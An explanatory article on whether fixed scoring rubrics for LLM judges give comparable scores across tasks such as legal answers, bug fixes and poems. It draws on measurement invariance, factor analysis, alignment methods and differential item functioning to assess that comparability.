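# Do fixed judging rubrics mean the same thing across very different tasks?

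## Fixed rubrics and what comparing their scores assumes

A rubric is a written scheme for scoring a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays and projects, and developers of AI systems now use them to score what their models produce. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from educational measurement to the evaluation of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and then to their training.

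Some rubrics are written for a single assignment, but an evaluator applies a fixed rubric unchanged to many kinds of task. The evaluator scores a contract summary, a computer program and a poem on the same qualities, using the same descriptions of good and bad work, then averages the scores and compares the averages. How sound these comparisons are depends on whether a 4 for completeness means the same amount of the same quality in each task.

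### The parts of a rubric

The core of a rubric is a list of dimensions, each a named quality such as correctness or completeness. Each dimension has level descriptions, short texts on what weak, middling and strong work looks like. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, describes the usual layout as a grid with one row per dimension, where the assessor picks the cell in each row that best fits the work. Some cells describe typical features of work at that level. Others state only how much of the quality is present, from hardly any to a very high level, so the assessor has to decide how much counts as a high level.

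The scale is the set of numbers assigned to a rubric's levels, and these numbers influence scores independently of the level descriptions. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested several rubrics by keeping the descriptions and reversing the numbering, then converting the resulting scores back to the original order. If only the descriptions mattered, the converted scores would have matched the ordinary ones as closely as two ordinary runs match each other. The match was never closer than that in any of the 35 pairings of rater and benchmark, and the renumbering affected every rater to some degree.

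The raters in that experiment were LLM judges, which are LLMs prompted to score or compare outputs. Whether the rater is an LLM or a person, it is part of the measuring instrument, because two raters can read the same words and give different scores.

Under one common rule for combining scores, which Sadler calls "rate-weight-sum", the assessor multiplies each dimension's score by a weight and adds the results. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for LLM judges, divides the weighted sum by the total of the positive weights, so that full marks come to 1. With a weight of 3 on correctness and 1 on style, a fully correct answer that scores zero on style gets 0.75. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that such a sum assumes the items contribute independently and linearly. Good style can then make up for a missing fact, at the same rate in every task.

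Many recent rubrics replace broad dimensions with criteria, which are narrow, usually yes-or-no requirements for one task, such as "names the filing deadline". *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes a rubric as R(x), a set of items that may change with the prompt x (the single request that the model answers). A fixed rubric is the special case in which R(x) is the same for every x.

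### Five dimensions for every prompt

Arena-Hard Auto is a widely used benchmark of 500 difficult queries from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers. Its second version, as *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) describes it, combines 500 queries on subjects such as software engineering, mathematics and logic with 250 requests for creative writing. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, put one rubric to LLM judges on the original 500 prompts. The judge sees two answers, one of them from a fixed baseline model, and compares them on five dimensions:

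- Correctness: the answer is factually accurate and free of typos, and it follows every instruction in the prompt, including those on formatting and role-play.
- Completeness: the answer has all the information that its audience needs in order to understand it. Where the prompt names no audience, the judge is to imagine an average adult.
- Safety: where a full answer would break a law or might hurt someone, the assistant answers only the safe parts of the prompt.
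- Conciseness: the answer does not ramble or include unnecessary detail.
- Style: the vocabulary and sentence structure are varied and creative, and the tone is friendly unless the prompt calls for another.

For each dimension, the judge picks one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", which the researchers convert to a score from 1 to 5. No text explains what separates "better" from "much better", so an educator who uses the word "rubric" strictly would call this a rating scale with definitions instead. Feuer and colleagues also instruct the judge to consider how much each dimension should count for the given task and field before it gives an overall verdict. Overall verdicts from different fields may therefore rest on different weightings of the same five dimensions, even if the judge understands each dimension identically in both.

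### What people do with the scores

The most familiar use of such scores is to rank systems. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, compares each model's answers with those of a single baseline, an early version of GPT-4, and ranks the models by the result.

Evaluators also use a fixed rubric to see where a system is strong and where it is weak. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), a study of compact models that offer their users hints, reports one model's average rubric scores on three datasets as 4.070, 3.825 and 3.938, with an overall average of 3.949. Concluding that the model does better on the first dataset than on the second assumes that the rubric works the same way on both. Colleges do something similar with students. The *VALUE Rubrics* from AAC&U, an American association of colleges and universities, set out shared expectations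 for abilities such as critical thinking across all disciplines. But the association's *Critical Thinking VALUE Rubric* includes a note that the rubrics are not for grading, and that users should translate them into the language of disciplines and even of single courses.

The remaining use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a rater scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score may come directly from a rubric or indirectly through preference data, which are choices by people or models between outputs, typically a preferred and a rejected answer to the same query. A fault in the rubric does more damage here than on a leaderboard because training changes the model to fit the rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper on this kind of training, found that using one generic list of criteria for every prompt produced worse results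 than using lists tailored to each prompt.

### Completeness in a legal answer, a bug fix and a poem

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to contest an eviction notice. A rater who scores the reply for completeness will check whether it covers the deadline for responding, the grounds for a defence, the documents to gather, and the exceptions that might apply where the tenant lives. An omission can lose the tenant the case, and only a rater who knows the law will notice it. The reply could nearly always have mentioned something more, so a demanding rater may never give top marks.

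Suppose a programmer asks for a fix to a function that crashes on empty input. The rater checks whether the patch handles every way the crash can happen, and perhaps whether it includes a test. Coverage in the lawyer's sense doesn't make the patch better, and rewriting the neighbouring functions as well makes it worse. Many fixes are simply complete, and a rater can often confirm this by running the code.

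The third prompt is a request for a poem about a grandmother's kitchen. A rater might take completeness to mean that the poem has all fourteen lines of the sonnet the user requested, mentions the grandmother as well as the kitchen, or comes to a satisfying close. But a poet may break off a poem on purpose. Under the definition that Feuer and colleagues gave their judges, the poem should contain everything an average adult needs to understand it. A rater who applied that definition literally would mark down allusion and reward explanation.

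Sadler's account of student work suggests why a fixed rubric fits the poem least well. He observes that for some technical tasks, a few measurable properties (whether the solution works, how efficient it is, and how well it handles difficult test cases) cover everything people mean by quality. No such list is complete for essays and creative works, whose quality may depend on properties that nobody wrote down in advance. The bug fix is close to the technical tasks, the poem belongs with the creative works, and the legal answer is somewhere in between.

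### Why two averages may differ

Measurement specialists distinguish a score from the construct, which is the quality the score is meant to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators of generative AI should adopt this distinction from the social sciences, because abstract qualities cannot be observed directly and their meanings vary between uses, cultures and languages. They separate disputes over the concept, such as what completeness should mean, from disputes over the instrument, such as whether a particular rubric and rater capture that meaning. Statistical models usually represent the construct as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity used to explain the observed scores.

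Imagine that a system's legal answers average 4.0 for completeness and its poems 3.4. Three different things could produce the gap.

The poems may really be less complete. But with a pairwise rubric like the one above, each score measures the system's margin over the baseline model, so the system may write good poems and still score low because the baseline's poems are good too.

Or the rater may be stricter with poems. Severity is how demanding a rater is once the quality of the work is accounted for, and its effect on scores can be large. Rao and Callison-Burch had two LLM judges score the same reports from three research-assistant systems, using the same criteria, which experts had written for each question. One judge gave average scores of 0.692, 0.620 and 0.579, and the other gave 0.810, 0.771 and 0.618, so the differences come from the judges. Both ranked the systems in the same order,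 but the second judge scored one system 0.151 higher and another only 0.039 higher, so adding a constant would not convert one judge's scores into the other's.

The word may instead refer to a different quality in each task. If the rater checked the legal answers for coverage and the poems for a satisfying ending, then 4.0 and 3.4 measure different things, and the difference between them has no meaning.

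The raw averages cannot show whether the poems or the legal answers are better. In the simplest model, a task's average score equals an intercept plus a loading times the average quality of the outputs. The intercept is the score the rater gives when latent quality is zero, so a stricter rater has a lower intercept. The loading is how much the score rises for each unit of quality. The evaluator has two averages but six unknowns: an intercept, a loading and a quality level for each task. Infinitely many solutions fit, including some in which the poems are better than the legal answers. Scoring ten thousand more poems would estimate their 3.4 average more precisely but would not determine the unknowns. The evaluator needs outside information, such as outputs known to be equally good in both tasks. Even this model assumes that one latent variable lies behind both sets of scores, which may not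 be true.

### Repeatable scores and meaningful ones

Evaluators often defend a rubric by showing that its scores are reliable. Sadler defines reliability as the extent to which a score could be reproduced under different conditions, for instance by another assessor or by the same assessor on another day. Scores are valid if they measure what they are meant to measure. Low reliability weakens any conclusion drawn from the scores, but even reliable scores may measure the wrong thing. A rater who always judges legal answers by their coverage and poems by their form could be perfectly consistent on both, but the scores would still give no basis for comparing the answers with the poems.

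*PReMISE* (2026) tests reliability and validity separately. It tests reliability by checking whether several judge models agree, whether one judge picks the same winner on a second run, and whether scores stay stable when the rubric is paraphrased. It also measures how well the rubric helps a judge predict human preferences. This is some evidence of validity, although people may prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to the dimension's name.

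In the study of hint-giving models, an LLM judge that scored the same items twice was fairly consistent, with a correlation of 0.672 between the two sets of scores. But two rubrics meant to measure the same construct correlated at only 0.127 over 199 items from one model, and at 0.185 and 0.264 for two other models. Noise lowers such correlations, but if both rubrics were about as repeatable as the 0.672 suggests, they could still have correlated at up to about 0.67. At least one of them was therefore largely measuring something else. One of the two also scored hints higher when they were written without access to the model's memory, while human evaluators and automatic metrics favored those written with it. The researchers based no claims on that rubric.

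Reliability can vary with the material being judged. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that the reliability of LLM judges' coherence scores was between 0.70 and 0.87 on a set of conversations, but between 0.40 and 0.68 on HelpSteer-2, a collection of chatbot answers. The usual minimum is 0.7, so anyone who trusted the scores on HelpSteer-2 because they were reliable on the conversations would have been misled. Wallach and colleagues argue similarly that evidence for an instrument's validity in one context does not carry over to another, so evaluators have to examine validity again in each new context.

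### How much sameness each comparison needs

Ranking systems within one task requires the fewest assumptions. If two systems both answer legal questions, the rater's severity towards legal answers affects both averages and cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. It does not matter what completeness would mean for a poem. The comparison still assumes that the rater treats the two systems alike and that scores rise with the quality being measured. Rankings can then hold even when scores change greatly, as they largely did when Feuer and colleagues had a judge score dimensions one at a time instead of together.

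A ranking that pools several tasks also needs equal loadings to reflect average quality. Severity still cancels if every system answers the same prompts, but unequal loadings act as unintended weights on the tasks. For example, system A might be better at bug fixes by half a unit of quality, and system B better at poems by a full unit, so B is better on average. If the rater's scores rise by 1 point per unit for bug fixes but only 0.4 for poems, A gains 0.5 points on bug fixes and loses 0.4 on poems, so A ranks first. Equal loadings are also needed to claim that A's lead over B is larger in one task than in another.

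Comparing a single system's average scores across tasks requires the most assumptions. There is no second system to subtract, so differences in severity between tasks stay in the result. The scores must therefore measure the same construct on every task, with equal loadings and equal intercepts. Researchers who compare survey answers between countries make the same distinction. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of the European Social Survey, treats equal loadings as enough for comparing how a value relates to other variables, but requires equal intercepts as well for a common scale.

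Whether training needs scores to be comparable across tasks depends on the procedure. If it only compares answers to the same prompt, as with most preference data, a rater's strictness towards poems has no effect. If it pools raw scores from all tasks, training rewards whatever the rater marks leniently.

Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) report in *Measurement Invariance* that survey researchers who test for strict sameness of measurement across groups rarely find it, and that many researchers compare the groups' averages anyway.

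## Testing a whole rubric for equal meaning: measurement invariance

Survey researchers have long had to check whether a set of questions, about immigration for example, measures the same attitude in Germany as in the United States. They call this property measurement invariance. A rubric has it if outputs of equal quality get the same expected scores in every task. Invariance does not require all tasks to get equal scores, as Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) stress in their review of the methods, *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*. If a system writes better summaries than poems, an invariant rubric will give its summaries higher scores.

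Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, defines invariance in terms of probability. Scores are invariant if F(x | w, v) = F(x | w), where F is the distribution of the observed scores x, w is the latent quality, and v is the group, which here is the task. This means that someone who knew how good an output was could not predict its score any better by learning whether it was a poem or a summary. Nobody observes w, so researchers test for invariance indirectly, through a model of how quality produces scores.

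### The factor model

The factor model applies the intercept and loading from the previous section to single scores, and adds an error:

y = ν + λη + ε

Here y is an output's score on one dimension, η (eta) is the output's value on the latent variable, ν (nu) is the intercept and λ (lambda) is the loading. The error, ε (epsilon), covers everything else that affects the score, including rater mistakes and features that matter only for this dimension. The error averages zero, so if a task's outputs average α on the latent variable, their average score is ν + λα.

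Each dimension has its own ν, its own λ and its own error variance, and all of them may differ between tasks.

If raters give one score on each of five dimensions, η can represent only something broad that the five scores share, such as overall quality. The tests then show whether completeness relates to overall quality the same way in every task. To test completeness itself, the evaluator needs several separate scores for it, for example from four differently worded items, so that η represents completeness.

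### Two systems, summaries and poems

Suppose, for the sake of illustration, that the true parameters for one dimension are known. For summaries, ν = 3.0 and λ = 1.0. For poems, ν = 3.6 and λ = 0.4. System X produces work of quality η = 1 in both tasks, and system Y produces work of quality η = 0 in both. Over many outputs the errors average out, which leaves these scores:

| | Summaries | Poems |
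|---|---|---|
| System X (η = 1) | 3.0 + 1.0 × 1 = 4.0 | 3.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.0 |
| System Y (η = 0) | 3.0 + 1.0 × 0 = 3.0 | 3.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.6 |
| X's lead | 1.0 | 0.4 |

X is one unit better than Y in both tasks, but its lead shrinks from 1.0 point to 0.4 because a unit of quality adds less to a poem's score. Y looks 0.6 points better at poems than at summaries, although it is equally good at both. X gets the same score in both tasks only because the higher intercept and lower loading for poems cancel at η = 1. A system with η = 2 would score 5.0 for summaries and 4.4 for poems, and would appear worse at poems. Subtracting a constant from every poem's score would therefore not help. The evaluator would have to compute (y − 3.6) / 0.4, which requires knowing both the intercept and the loading.

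Real LLM judges produce distortions of this kind. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 LLM judge configurations with workers who had rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. They show that stretching and shifting a judge's scores separately for each task can give the tasks any averages without changing the order of the answers within each task. In one pair of tasks, from civil engineering and psychology teaching, a judge ordered the answers as the workers had, but its average score was higher than theirs on one task and lower on the other. They count more than 7,000 such pairs. The workers' ratings are an imperfect benchmark, since people from different occupations rated the two tasks and may have used the scale differently themselves.

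### Four levels of invariance

Researchers usually distinguish four levels, each of which adds a requirement to the level before it.

| Level | What must be the same in every task | What an evaluator may then compare across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which scores belong to which latent variable | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | The size of one system's lead over another in latent quality |
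| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average quality |
| Strict | Also the error variances | The spread of scores, and pass rates |

A rubric fails at the configural level if its dimensions group differently in different tasks. For example, completeness might rise and fall with correctness in legal answers but with style in poems. If the grouping is the same, the metric test checks whether each dimension responds equally strongly to quality in each task. The invented rubric above fails this test, with loadings of 1.0 and 0.4. If the loadings are equal, the scalar test checks whether raters score any dimension higher or lower in one task than in another for outputs of equal quality. Leitgöb and colleagues set similar requirements for comparing countries in surveys.

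Correlations cannot reveal unequal intercepts, because adding 0.6 to every poem's score leaves the correlations among poems unchanged. Meredith therefore insists that tests of the scalar and strict levels must model the average scores too. His example uses 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men. A model with the same loadings for both sexes fitted well only if it allowed some tests to have sex differences that the shared abilities didn't explain. Differences between the groups' averages on those tests therefore could not be taken as differences in the shared abilities.

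Researchers disagree about whether the strict level is needed. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies skip it, since unequal error variances do not affect comparisons of latent averages. Wu, Li and Zumbo consider it necessary for comparing constructs. For a rubric, the answer depends on what the evaluator reports. Suppose every output in two tasks deserves a 3.5, and the scoring errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 for summaries and 1.0 for poems. The average scores are equal, but about 16% of the summaries score above 4, against 31% of the poems. An evaluator who reports the share of outputs above a pass mark therefore needs equal error variances. Meredith raises the same concern about hiring: if a test is noisier for one group, equally qualified applicants have different chances of selection.

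A finding of invariance, at any level, applies only to the groups compared. Meredith warns that a test that is invariant between men and women may not be invariant once each sex is divided by age. Likewise, a rubric could be invariant between code and creative writing but not between sonnets and short stories.

### Fitting and comparing the models

The usual method is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, which Jöreskog introduced in 1971. Leitgöb and colleagues list several later reviews that explain how to test invariance with it, including one by Vandenberg and Lance in 2000. "Confirmatory" means the analyst states in advance which scores belong to which latent variable. Software then estimates the parameter values that best reproduce the observed averages, variances and covariances.

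The analyst first fits the configural model, in which every task has its own loadings, intercepts and error variances. The analyst then constrains the loadings to be equal across tasks, then the intercepts as well, and finally the error variances. These models are nested, meaning each is a special case of the one before, so each fits the data no better than its predecessor. The analyst accepts a level of invariance if its added constraint makes the fit only slightly worse.

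For a rubric with five dimensions, one latent variable and two tasks, the configural model has 10 degrees of freedom, which is the number of observed averages, variances and covariances minus the number of parameters to estimate. Requiring equal loadings across the tasks raises this to 14, adding equal intercepts raises it to 18, and adding equal error variances raises it to 23. A model with more degrees of freedom can fail to fit the data in more ways.

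A chi-square test can show whether the loss of fit is larger than chance would produce. But chi-square grows with the sample size, so in a large sample the test rejects invariance over trivial differences, and in a small one it misses serious differences. Most researchers therefore rely on fit indices:

- CFI, the comparative fit index, measures how much better the model fits than a baseline model in which the scores are unrelated. A perfect fit is 1.
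- RMSEA, the root mean square error of approximation, measures misfit per degree of freedom. Lower is better.
- SRMR, the standardised root mean square residual, measures the typical gap between the observed correlations and those the model predicts. Lower is better here too.

*Validation of the Warwick-Edinburgh Mental Well-Being Scale for the Mental Health Surveillance*, a study of German adults, uses typical cut-offs. At each step, CFI may fall by at most 0.010 and RMSEA may rise by at most 0.015. SRMR may rise by at most 0.030 when the loadings are constrained to be equal and by at most 0.015 when the intercepts are.

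The same data can pass on fit indices and fail on chi-square. *A Self-Determination Perspective in Healthcare*, an Italian study of leadership and job satisfaction, compared professional groups. CFI fell from 0.921 to 0.918 when the researchers held loadings equal, and to 0.909 when they also held intercepts equal. Neither drop exceeds 0.010, so they accepted the scalar level. Subtracting the chi-square values they report gives increases of 45.6 and 106.5, each for 18 degrees of freedom. Both are above 42.3, a level that chance alone would exceed only one time in a thousand. The two CFI drops add up to 0.012, so imposing both requirements at once would have failed the 0.010 limit.

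The cut-offs also leave room for discretion. *Personal Recovery in the General Population* reports a CFI drop of 0.011 at the scalar step, just over the limit, but accepts scalar invariance because the other indices were satisfactory. *Structural validation of a brief, multidimensional measure of psychological flexibility and inflexibility* required only two of three criteria to be met. In *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, Putnick and Bornstein (2016) found that psychological studies that report such fit indices also tend to report higher levels of invariance. This could mean the indices are too lenient or chi-square is too strict, but the association alone doesn't show which.

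Another weakness is the configural model, with which all the others are compared. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, criticises factor analysts for not testing it properly. If that model groups the dimensions wrongly, equal loadings show only that the same wrong description fits every task equally well. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026), which tested a questionnaire across student groups, illustrates the risk. Its configural models had a CFI of about 0.90, which the researchers call borderline, but CFI never fell by more than 0.002 at later steps, and they concluded that scalar invariance held. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) was stricter. No model of human personality fitted the answers that LLMs gave to personality questionnaires, so the researchers did not go on to compare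 groups.

### Ratings from 1 to 5

The factor model as written assumes that scores are continuous, but most raters must choose from a few whole numbers. The usual remedy is to assume that a continuous impression, y*, lies behind each rating. The factor model applies to y*, and cut-points called thresholds turn y* into a rating. A scale from 1 to 5 has four thresholds, τ₁ to τ₄ (tau). The output gets a 1 if y* is at or below τ₁, a 2 if y* is between τ₁ and τ₂, and so on, up to a 5 if y* is above τ₄.

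Thresholds can describe differences that a single intercept cannot. A rater might use 2, 3 and 4 in the same way for legal answers and bug fixes but almost never give a legal answer a 5, because it could always have included more. In the model, this makes only τ₄ higher for legal answers. Treating the ratings as continuous would spread this reluctance over the intercept and the loading, which might make the rater seem less responsive to quality.

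The order of the tests varies. The Warwick-Edinburgh researchers first made the thresholds equal, then the loadings and then the intercepts, while *Personal Recovery in the General Population* began with the loadings and treated equal thresholds as the scalar level. Yes-or-no criteria have only one threshold each, so an analyst cannot separate a shift in the threshold from a shift in the intercept. Rare ratings are also a problem. If no bug fix ever gets a 2, an analyst cannot tell τ₁ and τ₂ apart. Leitgöb and colleagues note that software can set the scale of y* in two standard ways, and that scores invariant under one may not be invariant under the other.

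### When only some dimensions pass

Full invariance is rare in survey data, so researchers often settle for partial invariance, which lets some items' parameters differ between groups. About a third of the 269 tests that Putnick and Bornstein reviewed ended in partial invariance. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, a common minimum is two items with equal loadings and intercepts. In a five-dimension rubric, correctness and conciseness might have the same loadings and intercepts for summaries and poems while the other three dimensions do not. Those two dimensions would then anchor both tasks to one scale.

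Partial invariance lets evaluators compare estimates of latent quality across tasks, but not raw averages. If raters mark poems half a point too generously on style alone, the raw average of five dimensions is still 0.1 too high for poems. An evaluator who finds partial invariance but publishes the raw averages leaves that error in the comparison.

Researchers also disagree about whether two anchors are enough. Leitgöb and colleagues cite simulations that found partial invariance insufficient, and a later, more detailed one that found it adequate under various conditions. The choice of anchors also matters a lot. The analyst usually starts from the scalar model and frees one parameter at a time, picking whichever would improve the fit most. Wen and Hu (2022), in *Investigating the Applicability of Alignment*, point out that this search can end at the wrong model when the starting model is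 far from the true one. Tests of single dimensions, covered in the next section, also require choosing anchors.

### Alignment, for comparing many tasks

According to *What to do when scalar invariance fails* (2016), tests of invariance usually fail when researchers compare many groups. Freeing parameters one at a time soon becomes unmanageable, because 50 groups produce 1,225 pairs to compare for every item. Asparouhov and Muthén introduced the alignment method for this situation in 2014, and Muthén and Asparouhov (2014) apply it to right-or-wrong test questions in *IRT studies of many groups*.

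Alignment begins with the configural model. Because that model has no common scale, the software gives each task an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This produces provisional intercepts ν₀ and loadings λ₀, which can differ between tasks merely because the outputs differ in quality. Suppose a task really has average quality α and standard deviation s. Its parameters on a common scale would then be

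λ = λ₀ / s and ν = ν₀ − αλ₀ / s.

Every choice of α and s fits the data exactly as well as the configural model, so the software chooses the values that make the intercepts and loadings as similar as possible across tasks. It adds up a penalty for every difference between two tasks, and the form of the penalty favours a few large differences and many tiny ones over many middling ones. The result is an estimate of average quality for each task and a list of the parameters that still differ markedly across tasks.

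Muthén and Asparouhov tried alignment on a test of civic knowledge. They used 17 questions answered by about 40,000 children aged 14 in 14 countries, in 1999 and 2009, and treated each country in each year as a separate group, making 28 groups. Chi-square tests decisively rejected both equal loadings and full scalar invariance. After alignment, 33% of the thresholds and 11% of the loadings still differed significantly in some group, an average of 22%. As a rough rule, they consider the results trustworthy if this average is no more than about 25%, and simulations based on these data supported comparing the countries.

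For a benchmark with dozens of tasks, alignment is more practical than freeing parameters by hand, but it assumes that most parameters are the same across tasks. Muthén and Asparouhov warn that if most items are non-invariant in the same way, the method will treat them as invariant and flag the items that actually are. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, when countries fall into clusters, alignment treats the largest cluster as the invariant one. In a benchmark made up mostly of coding tasks, the way raters apply the rubric to code would therefore become the standard, and poetry tasks would appear to be the exception.

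Another option is Bayesian approximate invariance, in which the analyst assumes that differences between groups are small, typically with a variance of about 0.01, instead of exactly zero. This works best when many small differences cancel out. A third option is a multilevel model, in which the analyst treats the tasks as groups sampled from a larger population and estimates how much intercepts and loadings vary among them. This requires roughly 30 to 50 groups at minimum, but it also lets the analyst test whether some feature of the tasks, such as having a checkable answer, explains the variation.

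### When every dimension shifts together

All of these methods compare the dimensions with one another, so they cannot detect a distortion that affects every dimension alike. Suppose all the loadings are 1 and a rater takes half a point off each poem on all five dimensions. The poems' average on each dimension then falls by half a point, as it would if the poems were half a unit worse. The scalar model fits perfectly, and the analyst concludes that the poems are worse.

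The example of X and Y has the same weakness. Suppose that all five dimensions, not just one, have an intercept of 3.0 and a loading of 1.0 for summaries, and an intercept of 3.6 and a loading of 0.4 for poems. The poem scores then fit the summaries' parameters perfectly if the analyst assigns X's poems a quality of 1.0 and Y's a quality of 0.6. The rubric passes the scalar test, and the analysis supports the false conclusion that Y is better at poems. The test would have detected the distortion only if some dimensions had been free of it.

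A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one, because failure at the metric or scalar level shows that at least some dimensions behave differently across tasks. The test can still pass when the rater is uniformly stricter, or uniformly less sensitive to quality, on one task. A general impression that affects every score would produce such a uniform shift, as would a bias against poems, and only evidence from outside the scores can rule this out.

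### When the groups are tasks

A search found no study that had run all four tests on rubric scores across AI tasks. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, proposed factor analysis for ratings of AI-written text but worked only with summaries. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls for invariance tests between people and machine-learning models, rather than between tasks, before anyone interprets their scores on a human test the same way.

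Multi-group analysis assumes that the groups are independent. This is reasonable when comparing countries, because each sample contains different people, but not when comparing tasks in a benchmark, where the same systems answer every task and often the same raters score them. Leitgöb and colleagues discuss a similar problem in schools. If researchers split pupils by gender, boys and girls from the same classroom end up in different groups, and the ordinary multi-group model is no longer appropriate. In a benchmark, the systems correspond to the classrooms, the outputs to the pupils and the task to gender.

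Ignoring the overlap can make results look more or less certain than they are. A strong system tends to do well on every task, so the averages of different tasks rise and fall together, and the ordinary formulas overstate the uncertainty in the difference between two tasks. They also understate the uncertainty in each task's own estimates, because outputs from one system resemble one another and carry less information than the same number from different systems.

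One solution comes from studies that question the same people several times. Each system is one row of data, with a separate set of columns for each task. Every task has its own latent variable, and the analyst lets these correlate, since a system that is good at summaries is probably good at legal answers too. The errors for the same dimension in different tasks may also correlate. The analyst can then test whether the loadings and intercepts are equal across tasks, much as before. *Factor structure and longitudinal measurement invariance of the K6* describes a version of this model for categorical answers, in which the first occasion fixes the scale and the average at the second is free to differ.

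When each row is a system, though, the data have few rows. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave a questionnaire to 25 LLMs, 30 times each. Repeated runs of one model are not independent, so Contreras weighted the data to give an effective sample of 25. The confirmatory model fit poorly (CFI = 0.528), and Contreras relied instead on the factors replicating across halves of the data.

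Twenty-five systems are too few to estimate loadings precisely. A correlation of 0.5 between two dimensions would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.75, so very different loadings could pass a test for equality. Three tasks with five dimensions each already require estimating 120 variances and covariances. Eight tasks would produce 40 columns of scores, more than the number of systems, and standard estimation methods would fail.

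Using outputs as rows gives far larger samples, but the loadings then describe how dimensions vary together among outputs, including different outputs of one system. The dimensions may vary together differently among the systems' averages. For instance, a system's longer answers might be more complete but less concise, while better systems might be both more complete and more concise. An evaluator who wants to rank systems needs the pattern among the averages. A multilevel model can estimate both patterns if there are enough systems.

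### A design that could work

The main requirement is many systems with a few outputs each, rather than a few systems with many outputs. In a standard formula from survey sampling, the effective number of outputs is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs per system and ρ (rho) is the share of the variance in scores that lies between systems. Suppose ρ is 0.2 and each task has 720 outputs. Twenty systems with 36 outputs each give an effective sample of 90, and adding prompts could not raise it above 100. With 120 systems and 6 outputs each, the effective sample is 360. The formula is exact only for averages, so it is a rough guide here. For comparison, Wen and Hu's simulations suggest that alignment needs about 350 independent cases per group when there are few groups and some parameters differ.

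The 120 systems can include different sizes and versions of the same model, as well as models instructed to answer carelessly, which also widen the range of quality. The survey that Lyu and Thompson drew on included answers from 47 system variants, so 120 is ambitious but not unrealistic. Because variants from one developer resemble one another, the analyst should check that the result holds when leaving out each developer in turn, as Contreras did.

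Four tasks would be enough, perhaps summaries, legal answers, bug fixes and poems. Each prompt would go to only one system, so that no two outputs share a prompt. Raters would score each output on its own, not against a baseline model's answer. To test completeness, they would use four separate items, with two ratings per item for each output. This design would need 2,880 outputs and 23,040 ratings for that one dimension. The ratings would be cheap to get from an LLM judge but very expensive to get from lawyers and poets.

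No rater should score more than one item for the same output. Otherwise the rater's general impression of the output can make the four scores correlate, and that correlation can be mistaken for a latent quality. Each rater should also score outputs from every task, or differences between tasks may only reflect differences between raters. Few people can judge both case law and code, so a human study would need at least some raters who can judge two tasks to link the groups. An LLM judge can score all four tasks, but the results apply only to that judge.

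The evaluator should decide in advance how large a difference matters, say 0.2 points on the final average, and simulate data to check that the planned sample could detect it. The usual cut-offs for fit indices can't replace this step, because a 0.010 drop in CFI doesn't correspond to a fixed number of rubric points. If full invariance fails, the evaluator can split the data into halves containing different systems, search for anchors in one half, and test them in the other.

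Finally, the test needs outputs whose relative quality is known independently of the ratings. The evaluator could take good outputs from each task, remove one required element from each, and mix the intact and damaged versions in with the other outputs that raters score. If the damage lowers scores by a full point for summaries but only 0.4 for poems, the loadings may well differ, even when scores on all the items rise and fall together. That inference holds only if losing one element harms a poem as much as it harms a summary.

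## Testing one dimension or one rater: differential functioning

When a rubric fails an invariance test, the evaluator still has to find out which dimension caused the failure. Exam boards have a similar problem with single questions. Henninger, Debelak and Strobl (2022), in *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees*, give the example of a maths question written in English, which may be harder for pupils who are not native speakers, even if they are just as good at maths. Testers call this differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when members of two groups who are equal on the construct have different chances of a given score on one item.

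When a rubric is tested for differential item functioning (DIF), the item is a dimension such as completeness, the group is the task, and the case is an output instead of a pupil. Completeness shows DIF between summaries and poems if a summary and a poem of equal quality have different chances of receiving a given completeness score. Unlike a multiple-choice exam, a rubric needs a rater, so the difference may come from the dimension's wording or the rater's habits.

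### Comparing matched cases

Wallin and Huang (2026) stress in *Differential Item Functioning* that a gap in raw scores is not evidence of DIF, because one group may really be better. Testers call this true difference "impact" and separate it from DIF by comparing only cases that are equally good.

In an invented example, a rater marks 150 summaries and 150 poems as complete or incomplete, and an analyst uses the scores on all dimensions to sort the outputs into weaker and stronger ones.

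| | Summaries marked complete | Poems marked complete |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker outputs | 25 of 50 (50%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |
| Stronger outputs | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| All outputs | 105 of 150 (70%) | 70 of 150 (47%) |

Poems pass 23 percentage points less often than summaries, partly because more of the poems are weak. If the poems had the same mix of weaker and stronger outputs as the summaries, 56% of them would have passed, so the difference in quality accounts for about 9 points. The other 14 points are the DIF, because they come from differences between matched outputs.

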